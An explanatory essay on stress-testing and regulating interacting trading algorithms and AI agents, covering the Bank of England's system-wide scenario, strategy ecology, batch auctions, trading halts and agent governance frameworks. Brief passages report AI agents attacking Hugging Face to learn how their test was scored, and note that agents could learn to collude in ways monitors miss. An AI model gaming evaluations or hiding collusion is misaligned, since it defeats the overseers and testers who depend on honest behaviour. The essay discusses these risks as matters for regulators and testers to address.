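Regulators can also ask firms what they would do. In June 2023 the Bank of England began a system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the first exercise of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024). About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties (firms that stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee trades) took part, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024).

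The firms had to imagine a sudden rise in the yields of British government and corporate bonds, and so a fall in their prices, along with the default of a hedge fund. BlackRock's *Views from the LDI desk* (2024) reports that the shock combined the conditions of March 2020, when the pandemic struck, with those of the 2022 crisis in British government bonds. In later stages, the organisers asked firms to change their assumptions, for example about how much they could borrow.

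The most useful finding concerned repo, short-term borrowing in which a firm sells bonds and agrees to buy them back. Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress* reports that banks cut risk and worried that borrowers might not repay, so some funds and other non-banks got less repo than they had expected. The Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* adds that dealers' limited balance sheets can stop them from lending more.

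A test of single firms would miss this. Suppose three funds each plan to borrow £4 billion from the same bank in a crisis, but the bank plans to lend no more than £9 billion in total. A regulator who checked any one of these plans might find nothing wrong with it, yet together the funds are £3 billion short and may have to sell bonds into a falling market. Foulger (2024) also concludes in *The SWES*, a speech for the Bank of England, that firms can each behave rationally and still create a danger together.

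Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* says that the markets and firms proved largely resilient, although the non-banks' mistaken expectations could have amplified the shock in other circumstances. But the exercise covered one severe scenario and gave no estimate of its likelihood. It also relied on firms to predict their own behaviour. A fund manager who plans to hold falling bonds may sell them when the losses are real, and a firm may be reluctant to tell its regulator that it would panic.

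Asking firms how they would act also works better for decisions that people have time to make than for programs that react within milliseconds. A firm may not know how its own algorithm would respond to an order book with no buyers unless it has simulated this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024) welcomes a commitment to update the findings periodically, which is necessary because firms' plans change.

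### Strategies as species

Farmer and Skouras suggest monitoring the mix of strategies in a market as ecologists monitor the species in a forest. The money invested in a strategy corresponds to the population of a species, and chances to profit from mispriced assets correspond to food. In the earlier *Market force, ecology and evolution*, Farmer proposed drawing a food web of markets to show who profits from whom.

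The relationship between two strategies, A and B, depends on how the size of each affects the other's return:

```
g(A,B) = change in A's return / change in the money invested in B
```

If g(A,B) and g(B,A) are both negative, the strategies compete. If both are positive, they help each other. If A gains from more of B but B loses from more of A, then A preys on B.

Farmer and Skouras give the example of mutual funds that keep a fixed proportion of their money in each company. When one share rises and another falls, such a fund sells some of the first and buys some of the second, which tends to reverse both movements. Pairs traders look for similar shares whose prices have drifted apart, and profit from these reversals by trading before the funds do. The pairs traders are the predators in this relationship, because they profit more when there are more of these funds, while the funds get worse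 prices when there are more pairs traders.

By 2007, thousands of funds used strategies of this kind. In August, several large firms that had lost money on mortgages sold their pairs-trading positions to raise cash. These sales caused losses at other funds that held the same positions, and many of those funds then sold as well. Nothing was wrong with the companies whose shares they were trading. Each fund could normally sell its positions within days or weeks, but only if the others were not trying to sell at the same time.

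Different strategies can also correct one another's side effects. If an order book contains many more offers to buy than to sell, some fast traders expect the price to rise and buy immediately. This removes more offers to sell and worsens the imbalance. The spread then widens, which attracts market makers, and their offers restore the balance. If the market makers leave, as many did on 6 May 2010, nothing stops the imbalance from growing.

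This suggests that diversity makes markets more stable, and Farmer and Skouras find support for this in simulations. They also acknowledge Robert May's contrary result for random ecosystems. There was little evidence from real markets either way in 2011, because researchers rarely had records that identified the traders.

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) applies the idea to a small simulated market with one share and one bond. Value investors buy the share when it seems cheap, trend followers trade on recent price changes, and noise traders act mostly at random. The money in each strategy grows with its profits and shrinks with its losses. On average, the market moves towards a balance at which all three strategies earn about the same return, with roughly 43% of the money in noise trading, 34% in value investing and 23% in trend following.

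In practice, luck kept pushing the market away from this balance, even over 200 simulated years. Investors need a very long time to tell skill from luck. Suppose one strategy has a ratio of annual return to risk of 0.6 and another has a ratio of 0.5. Confirming the difference with the usual statistical confidence takes about (2/0.1)² = 400 years. Investors therefore move money to the better strategy slowly and make many mistakes.

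The relationships between strategies also changed with how the money was divided among them. Near the balance, value investors gained when there were more trend followers. When value investors held 55% of the money, they lost when there were more trend followers, which had become their predators. A map of which strategies prey on which can therefore go out of date even if no firm changes its program.

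Volatility depended strongly on the mix. Scholl and colleagues summarised it with this formula, in which each name stands for that group's share of the money:

```
predicted volatility = 107 · trend followers − 68 · value investors + 2.4 · noise traders
```

At the balance, the formula gives about 2.5. If a tenth of all the money moves from value investors to trend followers, it gives about 20, eight times as much. The formula explained 79% of the variation in volatility over 200 simulated years, but Scholl and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same simulated history, so this figure does not show how well the formula would forecast a new one. The formula is also rough, because volatility in the simulation stays low for most mixes and rises sharply at a boundary. Still, it gives regulators something specific to measure, since they potentially have access to the balance sheets of all the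 firms in a market.

### Watching algorithms in the field

Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues propose more broadly in *Machine behaviour* (2019) that researchers study algorithms as biologists study animals, by watching them where people use them as well as by examining their inner workings. They adapt four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animals. For a pricing program, these would be what triggers a price cut, how the program came to respond that way, what the response achieves for the program's owner, and why such programs have spread. They ask these questions about single machines, groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people.

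The study of German petrol stations is a good example of field observation, although its aim was narrower. Field observation doesn't require a realistic simulation, but it captures few extreme events. It is therefore most useful for learning how algorithms usually behave, so that researchers can build better simulations of what they might do in a crisis.

Secrecy limits both kinds of work. Scholl and colleagues compare studying a market without knowing who traded with whom to recording that one animal ate another without knowing the species of either. Firms resist releasing records that identify traders because rivals might reconstruct their strategies, even if codes replaced the names. According to Farmer and Skouras, even regulators could need months to trace who had placed a suspicious order.

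Researchers can study some extreme behaviour by simulating the system. Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* describes how Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and his team reproduced spoofing in a simulated market to learn what traces it leaves, so that regulators could recognise it in real records. Simulation doesn't require access to any firm's code, but researchers can look only for strategies that they have thought of or their programs have found, and a firm's algorithm may have found another.

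People and programs may also behave differently once they know about a test. Farmer and Skouras suggest that an authority could halt trading if strategies became too alike or firms had borrowed too much. If traders knew what would trigger a halt, some might sell early to avoid being caught in it, and so cause it. AI agents can also respond to being tested. Some attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored. Testers can vary their scenarios and keep some secret, but they also need records of ordinary use to check whether behaviour in the test was typical.

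In older simulations such as that of Gao and colleagues, the traders follow rules that the researchers wrote. Simulations built with language models avoid this weakness because they can contain the same models that companies deploy. Bansal and colleagues simulated a market of customers and restaurants this way in 2025, and Ross and colleagues simulated a financial market in 2026.

The simulated agents may still differ from deployed ones. A company gives its agent private instructions, tools and a memory of earlier work, and the model's maker may replace the model at any time. Fish and colleagues found that a small change in the wording of instructions changed prices substantially, so a simulation with one set of instructions may be a poor guide to a market in which every firm writes its own. Researchers can vary the instructions from run to run, but they have to guess what firms would write.

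The amount of computation required is another obstacle, especially for rare events. A market with 100 language-model traders and 100 rounds requires 10,000 decisions per run. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, finding it by random repetition would take around 10 billion decisions. Directed search could greatly reduce this number. In the market of Ross and colleagues, for example, a program could search for the most plausible set of false comments that would cause a crash, instead of relying on researchers to write them. The program would need an estimate of how likely each comment was, which is harder to obtain than the radar records behind the aircraft simulations.

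The best way to check a simulation is to use it to forecast something that has not happened yet. Gao and colleagues mention that Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin used an agent-based model to study how the NASDAQ exchange would work after it began quoting prices in decimals. Researchers could publish similar forecasts before a new kind of trading agent enters a market, then compare them with the market's records. Most of the comparison would cover ordinary days, though, because years might pass before a crash allowed researchers to check the forecasts of extreme behaviour.

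## Which designs and rules make joint behaviour more predictable?

Smaller learning steps, forgetting past experience and optimistic learning methods make behaviour more stable in some games, but competitors choose their own algorithms and nobody can make them all use the same method. Whoever controls the setting has other options. An engineer who trains several networks can change their payoffs, an exchange can change when trades happen, and a regulator can make firms test their programs or switch them off.

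### Payoffs that cancel in pairs

In *Smooth Markets*, Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) looked for games in which players who behave well alone also behave well together. Players who behave well alone often don't do so together. For example, suppose one player controls x and another controls y, and each earns xy minus 0.05 times the square of its own number. Each player has a single best number if the other's stays fixed. But if both start at 1 and keep adjusting their own number in the direction that increases their earnings, both numbers grow without limit, because raising either one makes a larger value of the other more profitable.

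Now suppose the second player loses xy whenever the first gains it, with the same penalties as before. Apart from the swapped roles, this is the earlier xy game with penalties, in which players who take small enough steps spiral inwards. It is also a small example of a smooth market, in which every player's profit has the form

```
profit of i = f_i(i's choice) + [sum over other players j of g_ij(i's choice, j's choice)]
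with g_ij = −g_ji
```

The first term depends only on the player's own choice. The other terms work like transfers between pairs of players, so whatever i gains from j, j loses.

The slope of a player's profit measures how much the player expects to gain by moving. In the first game, both slopes are 0.9 at the starting point, and their squares add up to 1.62. When both players move, this total rises at a rate of about 2.92, because each player's move steepens the other's slope. Each move would flatten the player's own slope if the other player stood still, so adding up these two separate effects wrongly predicts that the total will fall at a rate of about 0.32. In a smooth market, the effects that players have on each other's slopes have opposite signs and cancel, so the separate predictions add up to the correct result for the whole group. Balduzzi and colleagues call this property legibility.

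They use it to prove that an equilibrium attracts nearby play if each player would lose by moving slightly away from it. This holds even if some players learn much faster than others. If every player's returns eventually diminish, play also stays within bounds, but it may not settle. One of their examples ends in a permanent cycle. The proofs assume continuous time, so they do not rule out the outward spirals that large steps can cause.

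The condition on payoffs excludes much of what happens in real markets. Two sellers can both gain by raising their prices. A driver who joins a crowded road delays the others without compensating them, and a large order changes the price for uninvolved traders. Engineers can often arrange payoffs that cancel, and many image generators and programs that train by playing one another already come close. For markets, the idea can only suggest which side effects a designer might try to include in the participants' payoffs.

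### Trading in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first trader to react to news takes the whole profit. Every firm has to pay for speed because its rivals do, a situation that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. As a remedy, Eric Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then executes them together at a single price.

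Suppose someone is offering a share for $10.00 when news raises its value to $10.10. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest buyer gains 10 cents, and a buyer who arrives five millionths of a second later gets nothing. With an auction every tenth of a second, the slower buyer misses out only if an auction falls between the two orders, a chance of 1 in 20,000. Otherwise both buyers are in the same auction and compete on price. If one bids $10.02, the other can bid $10.04, and so on until most of the 10 cents goes to the seller. The seller may also have time to withdraw the old offer.

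Batches have to last much longer than the differences in speed between traders. *Libra* (2019) calculates how often a trader who is one millisecond slower than a rival would win, assuming that each is equally likely to win when both are in the same batch. The slower trader wins 25% of the time if batches last two milliseconds, and about 33% if they last three.

Batching also has drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that all traders have to wait for the auction, including those for whom waiting is expensive, and can't be sure their orders will go through.

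There is little evidence about how a whole market would respond to frequent batch auctions. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), major exchanges had not adopted the proposal, though some had tested related ideas. In Europe, these auctions are a growing alternative to continuous trading, and in April 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority asked for evidence about their effects. But they operate alongside continuous markets, where firms can still race to trade first.

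Taiwan made the opposite change in March 2020, when its stock exchange moved from batches to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer in the order book more than doubled and that spreads narrowed. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in continuous trading. March 2020 was also the height of the pandemic sell-off, so some of the improvement may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that batching narrows spreads.

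It is also not clear that batching would prevent crashes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) develops a theory in which an order's effect on the price in a continuous market grows with the square root of its size, so an order 100 times smaller still moves the price a tenth as much. Auctions would make the effect proportional to size, so small orders would disturb the price less. But the paper concludes that auctions would have to be about an hour apart to make prices much more stable, and that people might then set up other markets to trade in between. In the crash of 6 May 2010, the mutual fund's program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, and auctions every tenth of a second would not have changed that rule.

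### Halts and price bands

A trading halt breaks a feedback loop by stopping everyone at once, as the five-second pause did during the 2010 crash. After the crash, American exchanges introduced price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. The band for large companies is normally 5% either way, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. A 5% band around $39.98 would have blocked any trade in Accenture below about $37.98, including the sales at one cent. Separate rules halt the whole American stock market if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

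Price bands work best against accidents like Accenture's, where the order book was briefly almost empty. They are less clearly helpful when many people have good reason to sell. Traders who expect a halt may sell early and help cause it, which economists call the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when the prospect of a trading halt may have made investors rush to sell. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first pause, when the market had been open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so it is hard to say how far prices would have fallen without the rule. But the two limits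 were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to hurry.

Long pauses can also stop investors from reducing their risk. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports that the exchange shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they could not rebalance their portfolios during a sell-off. Analysts warned that the change could expose investors to larger price swings. A halt in one share may also cause trouble elsewhere if a fund that needs cash sells other assets instead.

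### Testing and stopping trading algorithms

Regulators also make firms control their own programs. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Such a rule helps only if the firm's controls work. Knight Capital was already subject to it when its server ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC penalised the firm for breaking the rule.

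European rules that took effect in January 2018 are more detailed. A firm must test its trading algorithms separately from the live market and check that they will not contribute to disorderly trading. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Exchanges must be able to identify which algorithm produced each order, which makes crashes easier to reconstruct.

Such tests are worse at catching problems that come from interaction. A firm can replay yesterday's orders to its program, but the other traders' recorded orders will not change in response to what the program does.

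### Registers, licences and automatic shutoffs

Outside finance, few algorithms face comparable rules. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, worry about programs whose owners do not know which other programs theirs will interact with. In one of their examples, several companies might each calculate that 2 a.m. is the cheapest time to charge their customers' electric cars, and the grid could fail if they all started charging at once.

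Chiodo and Müller suggest a public register of the most important systems, listing who controls each one, where it operates and roughly how it behaves. In the electricity example, a grid operator could use it to see how many chargers follow the same schedule. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so Chiodo and Müller would limit registration to large-scale or high-risk systems. They also propose licences for people or companies that develop or run algorithms, who would need training first and could lose the licence after causing harm.

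Part of their case rests on counting pairs. A group of 100 systems can form 4,950 pairs. If regulators made half the systems safe to interact with, only 1,225 pairs, about a quarter of the total, would contain no safe system. This calculation is too optimistic if it treats registered systems as safe, because knowing that a program exists does not prevent it from reacting badly to another. Some failures also need three or more participants, as in the aircraft encounters where every pair followed a sensible rule.

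The argument is more convincing for Chiodo and Müller's third proposal, automatic shutoffs, because stopping one participant can be enough to break a loop. When one of the two Amazon booksellers turned off its pricing program, the price of *The Making of a Fly* stopped rising. Choosing the trigger is hard. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades per minute could have saved Knight, but a broker of Knight's size would exceed that limit on an ordinary day. Comparing the program's trades with its customers' orders would have been a better check, since the program kept trading after it had filled those orders. Other algorithms may have no customer orders to compare with.

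Chiodo and Müller describe their work as an early concept paper, and they offer no trial of the register or the licences outside finance.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues published a more detailed framework in an August 2026 report for the Australian government. It sorts controls by who can apply them. A company that runs all the agents in a system can change or stop any of them. Companies that share a platform can agree on rules for it. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, so a company's main options are to limit what its own agents do and to treat the others as untrustworthy.

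Reid and colleagues give the example of a market in which agents choose energy suppliers for households. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response, so they all move to the next supplier, and the cycle continues. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the switch. This would give people time to notice and step in, but it might not weaken the cycle. If every agent waited a day, they would all still switch together, and on older information. Spreading the switches over several days would be more likely to help, because the supplier could adjust its price before all the agents had arrived.

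They also propose circuit breakers that first slow the agents down and stop them only if the problem gets worse. Most of these ideas have a counterpart that people already use elsewhere:

| Control for agents | Existing counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Halts on stock exchanges | Anyone with the power to stop agents across several platforms |
| Joint testing | The Bank of England's exercise with about 50 firms | A permanent test environment where rival companies can enter their agents |
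| Proof of who is responsible for an agent | Certificates that identify websites | A widely trusted organisation to issue them |
| Monitoring of the whole population | Surveillance by a single exchange | Anyone who can see activity across the open internet |

Identifying each agent's owner matters because many other controls depend on it. For example, a limit on how often each agent can act achieves little if its owner can create a hundred more. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook.

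The framework lists options but does not show how well they would work together. The operator of a shared platform could introduce delays, limits and joint tests now. A halt across the open internet would need agreements that do not exist yet, and it is unclear whether anyone who ordered one would have legal protection.

### Rules as one more thing to adapt to

A sceptic could reply that optimisers will treat any rule as part of the problem they are solving. Mannix (2013), in *Public Interest Comment on The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's Concept Release*, gives the example of fishing crews that buy bigger and faster boats when regulators shorten the season to protect fish. If regulators then restrict the equipment, the crews keep competing by putting their extra effort into something else.

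Mannix's remedy for financial markets is to let traders choose venues that delay orders by a random amount, so that news can reach everyone before the orders take effect. But traders could adapt to this too, by sending several copies of each order. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 milliseconds, a single order waits 5 milliseconds on average. A trader who sends ten copies, each with its own delay, and cancels the rest when the first gets through waits only about 0.9 milliseconds on average. The exchange could give all of a trader's orders the same delay, but the trader might then open more accounts.

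Secrecy is another possible defence. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the conditions that trigger a circuit breaker, so that agents cannot exploit them. This makes it harder to sell just before trading halts. But agents might discover the limit by experimenting, and investors who don't know when a halt will come may leave even earlier. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because agents trained to avoid messages that look like collusion may learn to collude in ways that the monitor misses.

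Participants will adapt to a rule, but that doesn't make every rule useless. A fixed rule, unlike a rival's algorithm, doesn't change while they learn. Rules also differ in which responses they make profitable. In a batch auction, a trader who can no longer win by being slightly faster has to offer a better price, as the designers intended. When the price nears a known limit that triggers a trading halt, traders may profit by selling sooner, which makes the halt more likely. Before introducing a rule, a regulator could test it in a simulated market, using learning programs rewarded only for profit, to see which kind of response they find.
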